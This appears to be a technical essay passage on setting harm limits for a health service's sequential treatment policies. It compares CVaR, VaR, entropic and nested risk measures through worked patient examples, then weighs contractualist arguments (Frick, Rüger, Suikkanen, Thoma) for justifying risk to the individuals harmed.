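Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn against the common mistake of calculating CVaR by averaging everything beyond the VaR. Under Policy 2, the VaR at α = 1% is 0, because only 0.1% of patients suffer any harm. The CVaR is 10, since the worst 1,000 patients are 100 who died and 900 who were unharmed. Averaging over everyone at or above the VaR gives 0.1 instead, and averaging over everyone strictly above it gives 100. Křetínský and Meggendorfer (2018), in *Conditional Value-at-Risk for Reachability and Mean Payoff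 in Markov Decision Processes*, give an example in which this mistaken average gets worse as the tail widens to include better outcomes.

### Three policies and three tails

| Policy | Expected harm | CVaR, α = 10% | CVaR, α = 1% | CVaR, α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: harm 1 to 10% of people | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2: harm 100 to 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 3: harm 500 to 0.1% | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

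At α = 10%, a temporary side effect for one patient in ten and a death for one in a thousand score the same, as they do under expected harm. The two policies score differently only when α is smaller than the share of patients who have the side effect. At 1% the deaths score ten times as high as the side effects, and at 0.1% a hundred times. Policies 4 and 5 have the same figures as Policy 2 because this CVaR is pooled.

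The first column of CVaR figures is ten times the expected harm in every row. This is no coincidence. Suppose at most a share α of patients suffer any harm. Raising ν from zero then costs 1 per unit and saves P(C > ν)/α, which is at most 1, so the minimum is at ν = 0 and

CVaR_α(C) = E[C]/α.

When the probability of harm is below α, the limit CVaR_α(C) ≤ d is equivalent to the expected-harm limit E[C] ≤ αd. With α at 5%, the "worst 5%" under Policy 2 would be 5,000 patients, the 100 who died and 4,900 who had no harm at all, so averaging over the group would obscure the deaths.

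The limit then has the same weakness as an expected-harm limit. With α = 1% and d = 10, it allows 100 deaths that count as 100 each, 20 that count as 500 each, or one catastrophe that counts as 10,000. Narrowing the tail does not remove this exchange. At α = 0.1%, the average is 100 whether each of the worst 100 patients has a harm of 100 or one has a harm of 10,000 and the other 99 have none.

### Converting one limit into another

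Since harm is never negative, three conversions hold for any policy:

- If CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, then E[C] ≤ d, because the average of the worst outcomes is never below the average of them all.
- If CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, then P(C > d) ≤ α, because the VaR is never above the CVaR.
- If E[C] ≤ αd, then CVaR_α(C) ≤ d, because setting ν = 0 in the formula already gives a value of at most d.

The first two guarantee little. With α = 1% and d = 10, they say only that the expected harm is at most 10 and that at most 1% of patients suffer more than 10. For severe harm there is a better bound. Take a level x above d. If more than a share α of patients reached it, the CVaR would be at least x and would break the limit. So they all fit inside the worst share, where they contribute at least P(C ≥ x) · x/α to the average, and therefore

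P(C ≥ x) ≤ αd/x for every x above d.

With α = 1% and d = 10, the limit allows at most 0.1% of patients to die, and at most 0.02% to die in the way that counts as 500 units of harm.

An expected-harm limit of 0.1 gives exactly those two figures. The CVaR limit is the looser of the two, because every policy that meets E[C] ≤ 0.1 also meets it, and so does a policy that does a harm of 10 to everybody. If a designer instead set each limit so that Policy 1 just passes, the CVaR limit would be 1, which allows at most 10 deaths, and the expected-harm limit would be 0.1, which allows up to 100. Saying that a CVaR limit is stricter therefore means little without the values of α and d.

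The bound also implies that, under any policy that meets the limit, harm worse than d has a probability below α. Such severe harm therefore makes up only part of the tail being averaged, and it counts there in proportion to its probability. The rescaling thus normally applies to the harms that worry people most.

When the only harm is one that happens at most once, with a fixed severity h and a probability p below α, all three kinds of limit cap p:

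- E[C] ≤ d becomes p ≤ d/h.
- P(C ≥ h) ≤ δ becomes p ≤ δ.
- CVaR_α(C) ≤ d becomes p ≤ αd/h.

For death, scored at h = 100, a health service could write the limit as "expected harm at most 0.1", "probability of death at most 0.1%" or "CVaR at α = 1% at most 10". All three allow the same policies, so the service should debate the number, and whether it applies to each patient or only to the pool, rather than the formula.

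### Choosing α

The formula starts to matter when mild harm is also common. The table compares four limits that each allow 100 deaths among 100,000 patients if no one suffers any other harm. The third column adds Policy 1's side effects among the surviving patients.

| α and d | Deaths allowed, no other harm | Deaths allowed alongside Policy 1's side effects | Largest harm everyone could suffer |
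|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0.1 (expected harm) | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 10% and 1 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| 1% and 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| 0.2% and 50 | 100 | 98 | 50 |

With a wide tail, side effects and deaths count toward the same allowance, so a system could offset extra deaths by reducing nausea. With a narrow tail, the limit on deaths stays close to its intended value regardless of side effects. But d has to rise as α falls, and the limit then permits a substantial harm to every patient, so another limit must rule that out.

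If death is the worst harm on the scale, setting d = 100 is dangerous because no average of outcomes can exceed 100, so a policy would meet the limit even if all 100,000 patients died. A designer might choose this limit at α = 0.1%, where Policy 2 has a CVaR of 100, expecting it to hold deaths at 0.1%.

This suggests that designers should first decide the highest acceptable probability p* of the severe harm, which has severity h. They then choose α, the fraction of worst outcomes to average, above p* but well below the frequency of the mild harms, so that mild harms do not fill the tail. Finally, they set the limit on the average to d = p*h/α, which is below h because α is above p*. For side effects in 10% of patients and deaths, with severity 100, in at most 0.1%, α = 1% and d = 10 would work. They should add a separate limit on mild harm. If they only want to report the average, not limit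 it, they can set α equal to the probability of the severe harm, so that the average shows that harm at its full severity.

A narrow tail contains few people. Among 10,000 patient records, the worst 10% are 1,000 patients, the worst 1% are 100 and the worst 0.1% are ten. Suppose the true risk of death is 0.05%, so the true CVaR at α = 0.1% is 50. Samples of 10,000 records would contain five deaths on average. About nine in ten of these samples would contain between two and eight deaths, so their estimated CVaR would be between 20 and 80.

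For a single rare harm, an estimate of CVaR is no more uncertain, in relative terms, than an estimate of expected harm, because both depend on how many deaths the records contain. When severity varies, a narrow tail adds uncertainty, because the estimate then depends on how badly ten particular patients fared. Sarykalin and colleagues note that estimates of VaR are more stable than those of CVaR, and that CVaR can do worse on new data if the analyst has modelled the tail badly. VaR avoids this problem by leaving out the part of the distribution that is hardest to estimate. That may suit an investor, but a limit on VaR does nothing to prevent the deaths it leaves out.

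### Adding up separate treatments

In 1999 Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath proposed a set of properties for measures of risk, and named a measure that has them all "coherent". Applied to harm, with R(C) as the rating, they are:

- Monotonicity. If C is never larger than C′, then R(C) ≤ R(C′).
- Constants. Adding a fixed harm b to every outcome adds b to the rating.
- Scale. Doubling every harm doubles the rating.
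- Subadditivity. R(C + C′) ≤ R(C) + R(C′), so combining two sources of harm never rates worse than the sum of the parts.

CVaR has all four properties, but Sarykalin and colleagues explain that VaR fails subadditivity. Suppose a patient takes two drugs, one with a 0.8% risk of damaging her hearing and the other with an independent 0.8% risk of damaging her kidneys, and each injury counts as a harm of 100. At α = 1%, each drug alone has a VaR of 0. Together they carry a 1.6% risk of at least one injury, so their combined VaR is 100. The CVaR is 80 for each drug and about 101 for both, well below the sum of 160.

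A regulator can therefore divide a CVaR limit among clinics. If two clinics each keep their contribution to a patient's CVaR at or below 40, the patient's combined CVaR is at most 80. If each clinic instead meets a VaR limit, the patient's combined VaR can exceed the sum of the two limits. The clinics could also divide the probability that a chance constraint permits, just as designers can divide it among visits, so CVaR's advantage over chance constraints is smaller than this comparison suggests.

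Expected harm and maximum possible harm are also coherent, so coherence alone is not a reason to choose CVaR over them. The coherence properties concern only the amounts of harm and their probabilities, not how the risk is distributed among patients.

### Guarding against underestimated risks

A second formula gives the same number and suggests another reason to use it. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, write CVaR as

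CVaR_α(C) = the maximum over ξ of E[ξC], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

The weight ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome, as if an opponent were choosing ξ to make expected harm as high as possible. The opponent may multiply any outcome's probability by up to 1/α, but the probabilities must still add up to 1. Under Policy 2 with α = 1%, the opponent raises the risk of death from 0.1% to 10%, which makes the expected harm 10.

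A policy with a CVaR of at most 10 at α = 1% would keep its expected harm at or below 10 even if the designers had underestimated the risk of death by a factor of 100. This safeguard matters because records of rare deaths are limited. α can therefore also be interpreted as the size of the error the designers want the policy to withstand.

For treatment over many visits, Chow and colleagues prove that the opponent can act one visit at a time by multiplying the transition probabilities, as long as the product of the multipliers along any course of treatment does not exceed 1/α. The size of the error this covers depends on how many bad transitions the harm requires. Death requires only one, so if the limit is 100, the designers could have underestimated the risk of death 100-fold at every visit and the product would still stay within the limit. For nerve damage that requires four bad transitions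 in a row, the errors at all four multiply together. If the designers underestimated all four equally, the guarantee covers only about a 3.2-fold error at each, since 3.2⁴ is about 100.

The limit offers no protection against a harm that the model leaves out, because the model gives that harm a probability of zero, and multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. For example, if the designers never considered that the dosing table might contain a wrong entry, no value of α will account for that error.

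Designers who do consider such an error can apply CVaR to their uncertainty about the model, as *Markov Decision Processes under Ambiguity* (2019) does. They start with a belief about which model is true, calculate the expected harm under each possible model, and average those harms over the worst share α of models. Suppose they think there is a 0.1% chance that the entry is wrong. Under Policy 5, the expected harm per person is 100 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the CVaR across models at α = 1% is 10. Under Policy 2, the expected harm is 0.1 either way, so the CVaR is also 0.1. A limit of 1 on this CVaR would allow Policy 2 and forbid Policy 5, which no pooled limit on individual outcomes can do.

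### Partway through a course of treatment

For a fixed ν, a CVaR limit charges nothing until a patient's running total y reaches ν, and charges 1/α for each unit after that. With a multiplier λ on the limit, the equation for a patient who has passed ν is

V_t(s, y) = max over a of { γᵗ r(s, a) − (λ/α) c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V_{t+1}(s′, y′) } for y ≥ ν.

A limit on the average of the worst outcomes keeps applying the multiplier to a patient's harm after she passes the level, whereas a chance constraint drops it. The woman whose kidney damage brought her to 60 in March stays protected for the rest of the year, because each further unit of harm to her counts as much as the one before.

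The man at 45 also fares better. With ν = 50, the treatment that is certain to add 10 has an expected excess of 5. The treatment with an even chance of adding nothing or 1,000 has an expected excess of 497.5, so the system prefers the first.

Harm below ν doesn't count towards the CVaR limit, which leads to bad choices of its own. Suppose a patient with no harm so far is at her last visit. One treatment is certain to cause a harm of 40, and another has a 1% risk of causing a harm of 60. With ν at 50, the expected excess over ν is 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second. The CVaR limit therefore favours the first, although its expected harm is 40 and that of the second is 0.6. Adding an expected-harm limit would favour the second.

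Above ν, the system counts only the average further harm, so a certain further harm of 100 is equivalent to an even chance of 0 or 200.

The best policy has to keep track of past harm, because that harm changes what the system should do next. Chow and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott with showing in 2011 that the policy needs only the present state and the running total of harm. The designers can solve the problem for each trial value of ν with an enlarged state (s, y), as for a chance constraint, and then pick the best ν. *Controlled Markov Processes with AVaR Criteria for Unbounded Costs* (2015) extends this kind of result to costs that continue indefinitely.

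If harm is rare, the designers may not need the running total. They can fix ν at 0 and impose E[C] ≤ αd, which always implies the CVaR limit and requires no memory. They lose some reward if mild harms are common, because those harms then count in full.

Křetínský and Meggendorfer study another case that needs no total, where a course's result depends only on the first final state it reaches. Recovery might count as 0, disability as 50 and death as 100. A linear program then solves a problem with one CVaR limit in polynomial time. With CVaR limits on several quantities, the problem becomes NP-hard.

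They also point out that when a service chooses between policies at random, the CVaR of the mix need not be the average of the policies' CVaRs. Suppose one policy does a harm of 10 to everyone and the other is Policy 2. Both have a CVaR of 10 at α = 1%. If a coin toss decides which policy each patient gets, 50 patients die and about 50,000 suffer a harm of 10. The average harm among the worst-off 1,000 is then 14.5. The mix breaks the limit even though each policy meets it, which could not happen with a limit on expected harm.

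### A plan that contradicts itself

Suppose 1% of patients will develop a complication in June and the rest will be unharmed. The complication has two treatments. Treatment X always causes a harm of 20. Treatment Y has a 10% risk of death and otherwise causes no harm, so its expected harm is 10.

In January the service compares X and Y by CVaR at α = 1%. The 1% of patients with the worst outcomes are those who will have the complication, so the CVaR is their average harm, which is 20 with X and 10 with Y. The service therefore plans to use Y. In June a doctor makes the same comparison for one patient who has the complication. The CVaR of X is still 20, but the worst 1% of outcomes under Y are all deaths, so the CVaR of Y is 100 and the doctor chooses X.

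The service's choice changes because it applies the criterion at a later time, not because anything unforeseen has happened to the patient or the treatments. If the criterion were expected harm, the service would choose Y both times. An expected-harm limit can also lead to inconsistent choices over time, as Haviv's example shows, but there the inconsistency arises because several branches share one limit. A CVaR criterion can lead to inconsistent choices even when there is no limit.

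Y kills 100 of the 100,000 patients, while X causes 1,000 patients a harm of 20 each and kills none. A designer appalled by the January plan probably chose too large an α. At α = 0.1%, the January comparison also favours X, because the worst 0.1% of outcomes have an average harm of 20 under X and 100 under Y.

To follow the January plan, the doctor would have to use α = 100% in June, because all the patients with the complication belong to the worst 1% of the original population. In general, the tail share has to change at every visit, depending on what fraction of the patients in each state belong to the overall tail.

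### A shortcut that can understate the harm

Pflug and Pichler turned this changing share into an exact formula. If the present visit adds no harm, it is

CVaR_α(C | s) = the maximum over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(C | s′),

with the same restrictions on ξ as before. The opponent divides the tail among the possible next states. In the example, the complication has a probability of 1% and receives a weight of 100, so its tail share is 1% × 100 = 100%.

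Chow and colleagues used the formula to look for the best policy, with the tail share replacing the running total as part of the state. A running total may have no upper bound, but a tail share always lies between 0 and 1, so they could cover that range with a modest set of points and interpolate between them. The method was meant to give the best policy for every α in one calculation, and they tested it on planning a path across a grid with thousands of states. Many later papers adopted it.

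It can give the wrong answer. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) proves this with an example in rewards. Subtracting each reward from 100 turns it into a harm. Half the patients suffer a harm of 90 whatever the service does. The other half can take drug A, which has a 40% chance of causing a harm of 150 and otherwise causes none, or drug B, which always causes a harm of 100. The tail share α is 50%.

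With drug A, the worst half of all patients consists of the 20% with a harm of 150 and another 30% with a harm of 90, so the CVaR is 114. With drug B, the worst half is everyone who took the drug, so the CVaR is 100. The best possible CVaR is therefore 100, but the method gives 96.

The error comes from the order of the choices. In reality the service chooses the drug first, and that choice determines the worst half of outcomes. The method instead lets the service choose the drug after the opponent has divided the tail. If the opponent puts 40% of the weight on the second group, the worst split for drug A, the service chooses drug B and gets 94. If the opponent puts all the weight on that group, the worst split for drug B, the service chooses drug A and gets 60. The opponent does best by putting 60% of the weight there, which gives 96 with either drug. No actual policy achieves that figure.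 With a limit of 98, the method would wrongly report that the service could comply.

A finer grid of tail shares does not help. Hau and colleagues show that the formula remains correct for a fixed policy that ignores the tail share, that the running-total method is unaffected, and that a corrected version of the shortcut works for VaR.

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, explain the failure further. A policy that depends on the tail share can make the calculation inconsistent. In one of their examples, the policy takes a certain action only when the share in that state is at most 50%, but the resulting courses are so bad that the whole state belongs in the tail, which requires a share of 100%. They prove that for such policies the method's estimate, translated into harm, may be too low but is never too high, so a policy could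 appear to meet a safety limit while exceeding it.

They also prove that, in general, a single policy cannot be best for every α. In their example, the best policies for α = 25%, 50% and 75% need three different actions in the same state at the same tail share. So the designers should choose α first, then compute a policy for it. Whatever method they use, they can check the figure it gives by simulating complete courses of treatment under the finished policy, sorting them by total harm and averaging the worst share.

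### Other measures of the tail

Several other measures give the worst outcomes extra weight. The table shows four of them for the first three policies, with expected harm for comparison. The mixed CVaR is the average of expected harm, the CVaR at 1% and the CVaR at 0.1%.

| Measure | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| CVaR, α = 1% | 1 | 10 | 50 |
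| Mixed CVaR | 0.7 | 36.7 | 183.5 |
| Entropic measure, β = 0.05 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 362 |
| Entropic VaR, α = 1% | 1 | 75 | 374 |

Nested CVaR is missing from the table because it depends on when the risks arise. It applies CVaR at the last visit, then applies it again to the result at the visit before, and so on back to the start. With nested CVaR, a doctor's June recalculation no longer contradicts the January plan. In that example, nested CVaR selects treatment X from the start, and nobody dies.

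The drawback of nested CVaR is its extreme caution about harm that takes several steps. Suppose 1% of patients develop a complication and 1% of those die from it, which makes 10 deaths among 100,000. The ordinary CVaR at α = 1% is 1. The nested CVaR is 100, as if every patient were certain to die, because it takes the worst 1% twice. Chow and colleagues call this kind of measure "very conservative", since the worst can happen at every step. A limit on it would deny useful treatment to many patients to avoid very unlikely sequences of events. α would also be hard to explain to patients, because it no longer corresponds to any share of them.

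The entropic measure is (1/β) · ln E[exp(βC)], where a larger β means more aversion to severe harm. *Approximate Solutions To Constrained Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* (Kumar, Bhat and colleagues, 2022) describes the exponential approach as the most widely followed one in risk-sensitive MDPs, and notes that the measure approaches expected harm as β goes to 0. The entropic measure does more than CVaR to protect someone who has already suffered a lot. With β = 0.05, a small further harm to the patient at 60 counts about 20 times as much as the same harm to a patient at 0.

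The same exponential growth makes the measure hard to use. At β = 0.05, one death that counts 500 weighs as much as about 490 million deaths that count 100. At β = 0.01, it weighs as much as 86 of them. Chow and colleagues, in their work on percentile criteria, say that choosing this parameter is often challenging. Justifying a value for harm to patients seems close to impossible, because nobody has an intuition about β and small changes have enormous effects. The measure also lacks the scale property, so even relabelling a death from 100 to 200 can change which of two policies is better.

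The entropic value at risk, or EVaR, again uses a tail share α. Its opponent may also change the probabilities, but the overall change, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, must be at most −ln α. The opponent can multiply an individual probability by more than 1/α, and so can concentrate on a very rare harm. As a result, EVaR does not reduce to rescaled expected harm. At α = 10%, CVaR gives Policies 1 and 2 the same score of 1, while EVaR gives Policy 1 a score of 1 and Policy 2 a score of about 43.

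EVaR limits are hard to set, even though the measure sounds ideal for rare severe harm. At α = 1%, a limit of 50 allows a risk of death of about 0.0025%, or two or three deaths among 100,000 patients. A limit of 10 requires a risk below one in a billion trillion. No service could show that it met that limit, and any treatment with a real risk of death would fail it.

Mixed CVaR is easier to control. It is one of the spectral measures, which take a weighted average over the whole distribution and never give a worse outcome less weight than a better one. Sarykalin and colleagues suggest mixed CVaR when the extreme tail is hard to model. For patients, it also has the advantage of counting everyone's harm while giving the most weight to the worst-off. Suppose a policy causes the same deaths as Policy 2 but also does a harm of 40 to everyone else. The CVaR at α = 0.1% is 100 for both policies,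 but the mixed CVaR is 36.7 for Policy 2 and about 62 for the more harmful policy.

Mixed CVaR still counts a harm only in proportion to its expectation if the harm is rarer than every tail in the mixture. In the table, Policies 2 and 3 differ by a factor of five under mixed CVaR, as they do under expected harm. If the designers believe that a death after long suffering deserves more than five times the weight of another death, they would do better to raise its harm cost above 500, because patients and regulators can then see the number and object to it.

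## Justifying the limit to the person who is harmed

Any limit above zero allows some people to be harmed, and the designers should be able to tell those people why. They cannot appeal to a right never to be exposed to risk, because such a right would forbid almost everything, including the treatment the service exists to provide. Even driving to work and prescribing an antibiotic carry a small chance of killing somebody. Nor can they rely on a ban on harming others, which, as *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts* (2015) points out, cannot separate good risks from bad ones among the acts that might hurt someone. A duty of care can separate them, but only once somebody has specified what care requires.

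Adding up all the benefits and harms ignores who gets which. If a drug relieves mild pain in 100,000 people and kills 100 of them, the relief might outweigh the deaths in the total, but a widow could still ask why her husband had to die to relieve other people's mild pain.

Contractualism, a family of moral theories, compares people one at a time instead. In the best-known version, T. M. Scanlon's, an act is right if it follows from a principle that no individual could reasonably reject (Rüger 2018, *On Ex Ante Contractualism*). Each person can object only to what the principle does to her, and cannot add other people's losses to her own. One death therefore outweighs any number of headaches. Contractualists disagree about whether to compare what each person faces before anyone knows the outcome or what happens to each person in the end.

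### Three vaccines

The philosopher Johann Frick devised the standard test case. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated, and only one vaccine can be produced.

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but leaves each with one paralysed leg.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child an independent 0.1% risk of death and otherwise protects completely.
- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and fails in 1,000, whom doctors can identify from their genes.

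Vaccine 2 carries the same individual risk as Policy 2, and Vaccine 3 is a harsher version of Policy 4. About a thousand children die with either vaccine.

Frick defends ex ante contractualism, which discounts a person's objection to a harm by how unlikely the harm is. Rüger illustrates this view by scoring a healthy life at 10, life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. On these scores, Vaccine 1 is worth 8 to any child and Vaccine 2 is worth 9.99. If a child dies after Vaccine 2, the doctors can tell her parents that they chose what was best for her, given what anyone knew. They could not say this to a child's parents if they had known that Vaccine 3 would fail her. So Frick ranks Vaccine 2 first and Vaccine 3 last.

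For a health service, this amounts to a per-person limit that depends on the person's own benefit. Let π be the proposed policy and 0 the alternative, and let B(z) be the expected benefit to someone with record z, in the same units as harm. Nobody has an ex ante objection to π if, for every z,

E[C_π | z] − E[C_0 | z] ≤ B_π(z) − B_0(z).

If the condition fails for some people, π is justified only if someone else would lose more under the alternative. Both sides of the condition are expectations, so designers who keep z in the state can add the condition to the linear program for a constrained MDP, with one constraint for each group.

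### Counting the victim's objection in full

Scanlon originally held the other view, ex post contractualism, in which whoever ends up harmed can object to the full harm, however unlikely it was. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, explains its appeal with a case from Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one mine. One of them is certain to hit it and be seriously injured. Only you can clear the mine, but doing so would give you pneumonia, which is a tenth as bad as the injury.

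On the ex ante view, you may stay in bed because each labourer's 1% risk of a harm of 10 counts as 0.1, while your pneumonia counts as 1. Reibetanz Moreau replies that you know somebody will be maimed, and that not knowing who is no reason to discount the injury.

The case shows a weakness in any per-person limit on risk. When designers spread the risk of one certain death over more people, each person's objection gets weaker, though one person still dies. A cap of 0.1% allows 100 deaths among 100,000 patients and 100,000 deaths among 100 million, yet no single patient has a stronger objection in the larger group.

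Frick answers by imagining a child, Clara, who alone faces the choice between Vaccines 1 and 2. It makes sense for her to take Vaccine 2, and if she dies she has no complaint. It would be odd if a child who died among a million had a complaint merely because another child would probably have died if she had survived. That would let other people's losses strengthen her objection, which contractualists do not allow.

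The two views lead to very different conclusions about the five policies. The table compares each policy with a harmless pill that leaves everyone in some pain, which each person counts as a harm of 2.

| Option | Strongest objection before the outcome | Strongest objection after it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Policy 2 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Policy 3 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Policy 4 | 10 | 100 |
| Policy 5 | 0.1 | 100 with probability 0.1%, otherwise none |
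| Harmless pill | 2 | 2 |

The ex ante view forbids only Policy 4. It would allow Policy 4 too if the pain of patients with the marker were bad enough to count as 15, because a 10% risk of death, which counts as 10, would then be worth taking. A flat cap of 1% would deny them the drug. But it would allow a 0.5% risk to someone who gains nothing from the treatment, which the ex ante view forbids. So a cap on risk alone fits the ex ante view only roughly, and designers who accept that view should set different caps for mild and severe illness.

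The ex post view allows Policy 1 and forbids Policies 2, 3 and 4. It doesn't distinguish Policy 2 from Policy 4, which is one of Frick's complaints about it.

Policy 5 is a problem for both views. On the ex ante view, it is exactly as acceptable as Policy 2, so a designer who wants to rule out the death of everyone at once needs some other reason. An ex post contractualist might discount an objection by the chance that anyone will have it. But this would make Policy 5 much easier to justify than Policy 2, under which somebody is practically certain to die, and that ranking seems backwards.

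### Does the ex post view forbid useful activity?

Many philosophers have objected that the ex post view would ban aviation and bridge building, because someone will die in a crash or a fall and no one else would lose as much if the planes were grounded or the bridges were not built. The same reasoning would ban any painkiller with a rare fatal reaction.

Suikkanen reports that Sune Holm and others reply that these activities also save lives and prevent other serious burdens. If so, a ban would also harm people, and their objections would be just as strong. This reply works well for some medicine. Suppose an illness kills 1% of untreated patients and a drug lowers their total risk of death to 0.1%. Among 100,000 patients, about 1,000 would die without the drug and 100 with it. The strongest objection to either choice is that someone would die. When the strongest objections are equal, Scanlon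 allows the number of people affected to decide, so the service should use the drug.

The reply is weaker for treatments that only make life more comfortable. A drug that clears up a rash but kills one user in a million might not prevent any deaths to offset those it causes. Most people would accept such a drug for themselves, and a theory that forbids it to everyone looks too strict.

None of the three limits fully expresses the ex post view. Each allows severe harm if it is rare enough, whereas on the ex post view the severity matters and the probability hardly does. The nearest match is a pooled CVaR limit with α set at one person's share of the population. For 100,000 patients that is 0.001%, and the CVaR is then 1 for Policy 1, 100 for Policy 2 and 500 for Policy 3, as in the last column of the table. But with d = 50, even this limit allows a 0.0005% risk of death, or one expected death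 for every 200,000 patients. A closer fit would be a priority rule that minimises deaths first, then permanent injuries, and so on down the scale.

### How adding people up returns

Rüger argues that the ex ante view allows the adding-up that contractualism was meant to exclude. In his example, a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. The villain will shoot either at one box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which have heavier glass. The people in those 25 boxes would survive but be permanently disfigured, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the box with the weaker glass, contractualists agree that you must save her, because nobody else stands to lose nearly as much.

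Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the weak one and each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there. If the villain shoots at the weak box, each hostage's expected score is 25/26 × 10, or 9.62. If he shoots at the other boxes, it is 9.52. On the ex ante view, you should now let him kill the person in the weak box, even though only what you can see has changed.

In general, suppose that either one person would lose H or n others would lose h each, and that everybody is equally likely to be the one. Each person's expected loss is H/(n + 1) in the first case and nh/(n + 1) in the second, so everyone prefers the first whenever nh is greater than H, just as a utilitarian comparison of total losses would. In the villain's case, this comparison favours the killing once there are more than 20 others.

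Frick calls this "counting the numbers without aggregating", since the numbers matter only because they affect each person's own prospects. Rüger replies that the number of disfigured hostages does not affect how much any of them suffers, so it should not decide whether someone dies.

Among patients who look alike, a per-person limit on expected harm is therefore the same as a pooled one, and allows the same trade between deaths and side effects. But the ex ante view can help check the weights given to harms. If a death counts as 100 and a day of nausea as 1, a 1% risk of death counts the same as a day of nausea. Hardly anyone would accept that risk to avoid the nausea, so a death should count for much more than 100. If patients would accept a risk of no more than one in a million, a death should count for at least a million. Asking what one person would accept for herself is a better way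 to set the scale than picking round numbers, even for designers who share Rüger's doubts.

Another difficulty arises when no one knows which people will be harmed. Rüger describes a version of Vaccine 3 in which a test has identified 1,000 children whom the vaccine cannot protect, but a computer failure has erased their names. The vaccine would still fail the same children, but each child's known risk is back to 0.1%, so Frick has to allow it. Frick discusses a similar case, in which a test could identify the children but would be very expensive. He considers the vaccine justified there because there are limits to what anyone can be expected to spend on finding out more about one person. This implies that a service cannot plead ignorance of a gene variant that a cheap blood test would reveal.

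### Rules that look good in advance

Scanlon rejected the ex ante view for a different reason. A rule that picked a few people at random for painful and dangerous medical experiments, whether they agreed or not, might improve everyone's prospects, because each person would probably gain from the research and probably escape selection. Few people think that improving everyone's prospects would justify such a rule.

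Frick's answer is a "decomposition test". When a policy consists of several voluntary steps, each step must be justifiable to each person at the time of that step. The experiments fail the test at the step where someone straps down an unwilling subject, whatever her chances were before the draw.

The test gives designers a moral reason to apply a limit at every visit, not just the first. A doctor who prescribes a drug in June has to justify it to the patient then, whatever the patient's prospects were in January.

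### Objecting to the risk as well

Suikkanen tries to keep the ex post view without its strictness. In his version, people still object after the event, but they can also object to the risks they were exposed to. If Jones plays Russian roulette on Smith, Smith can object to the risk even if the gun does not fire. If it does fire, he can object to both the shot and the risk.

In the vaccine case, a child with a paralysed leg objects both to the paralysis and to having faced a 100% risk of it. A child who dies under Vaccine 2 objects both to dying and to having faced a 0.1% risk of it. If the risks carry enough weight, the first child's combined objection is stronger and Vaccine 2 is the better choice.

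Rüger scores death as a loss of 10 and the leg as a loss of 2, a gap of 8. The expected losses are 2 under Vaccine 1 and 0.01 under Vaccine 2. If the objection to a risk is proportional to its expected loss, the objection must be just over four times that loss to close the gap. The same calculation for Policy 2 and the harmless pill gives a factor of about 52. This would make the objection to facing a pain that is certain to occur 52 times as strong as the objection to the pain itself, which is hard to believe.

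Suikkanen accepts that the strength of these objections is open, and argues that some version of his view will match whatever the right verdicts turn out to be. That protects the theory from counterexamples but makes it a poor guide for someone who has to set a numerical limit. He seems right about the more modest point that a patient who was put at serious risk for no good reason has a complaint even if she wasn't harmed. A service that counts only deaths and injuries would miss that complaint.

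### One named patient against many unnamed ones

A trapped miner, Gareth, will die unless his company spends all its safety money on rescuing him. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 other miners from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. The ex ante view requires the company to rescue Gareth, because he faces near-certain death and each of the others faces only an extra 2% risk. Frick, who gives this example, finds that plausible. But the view still requires the rescue if there are a million other miners, when 20,000 more of them would die on average.

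Frick concludes that contractualism is only part of morality, and that the effect on everyone's well-being can override it. Rüger finds this ad hoc. He adds that an ex post contractualist could use the same reasoning to accept Vaccine 2 after all, on the ground that a million paralysed legs are too great a loss. Suikkanen argues that Gareth has an extra objection because people promise, at least implicitly, to help each other in an emergency. Suikkanen thinks this objection is decisive when there are 100 other miners, but that with a million, the danger of living under a rule that always puts rescue before prevention outweighs it.

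A strict per-person cap can require the same sacrifice. Suppose a patient has a 1.5% risk of death and the cap is 1%. Moving nurses to her ward would bring her under the cap but raise the risk for the other 99,999 patients from 0.1% to 0.15%. The cap requires the move, even though about 50 more people would die. A limit on expected total deaths would prevent this, but then the service may have no policy that meets both limits. The designers need to decide in advance which limit to relax, and by how much.

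### On whose behalf the system takes risks

So far, each person's risk has counted at its expected value. Many people are more cautious than that with their own lives, and designers have to decide whose caution the system should follow. Thoma (2022) calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. An automated system decides on behalf of either the individual user or operator it replaces or the designers and regulators who control thousands of its decisions at once.

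In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its only team to one of two accidents. The team is certain to save one person at the first, and has a 50% chance of saving three people and a 50% chance of saving nobody at the second. The expected number of people saved is higher at the second, at 1.5, but she thinks many human coordinators would choose the first and that this is neither irrational nor immoral.

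Then she repeats the choice 100 times. Always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average and has less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. A designer who makes the choice for the whole fleet would need a very good reason to prefer the cautious rule of always choosing the first. A low-level proxy, which acts for individuals, may therefore need to be risk-averse, while a high-level proxy should be risk-neutral.

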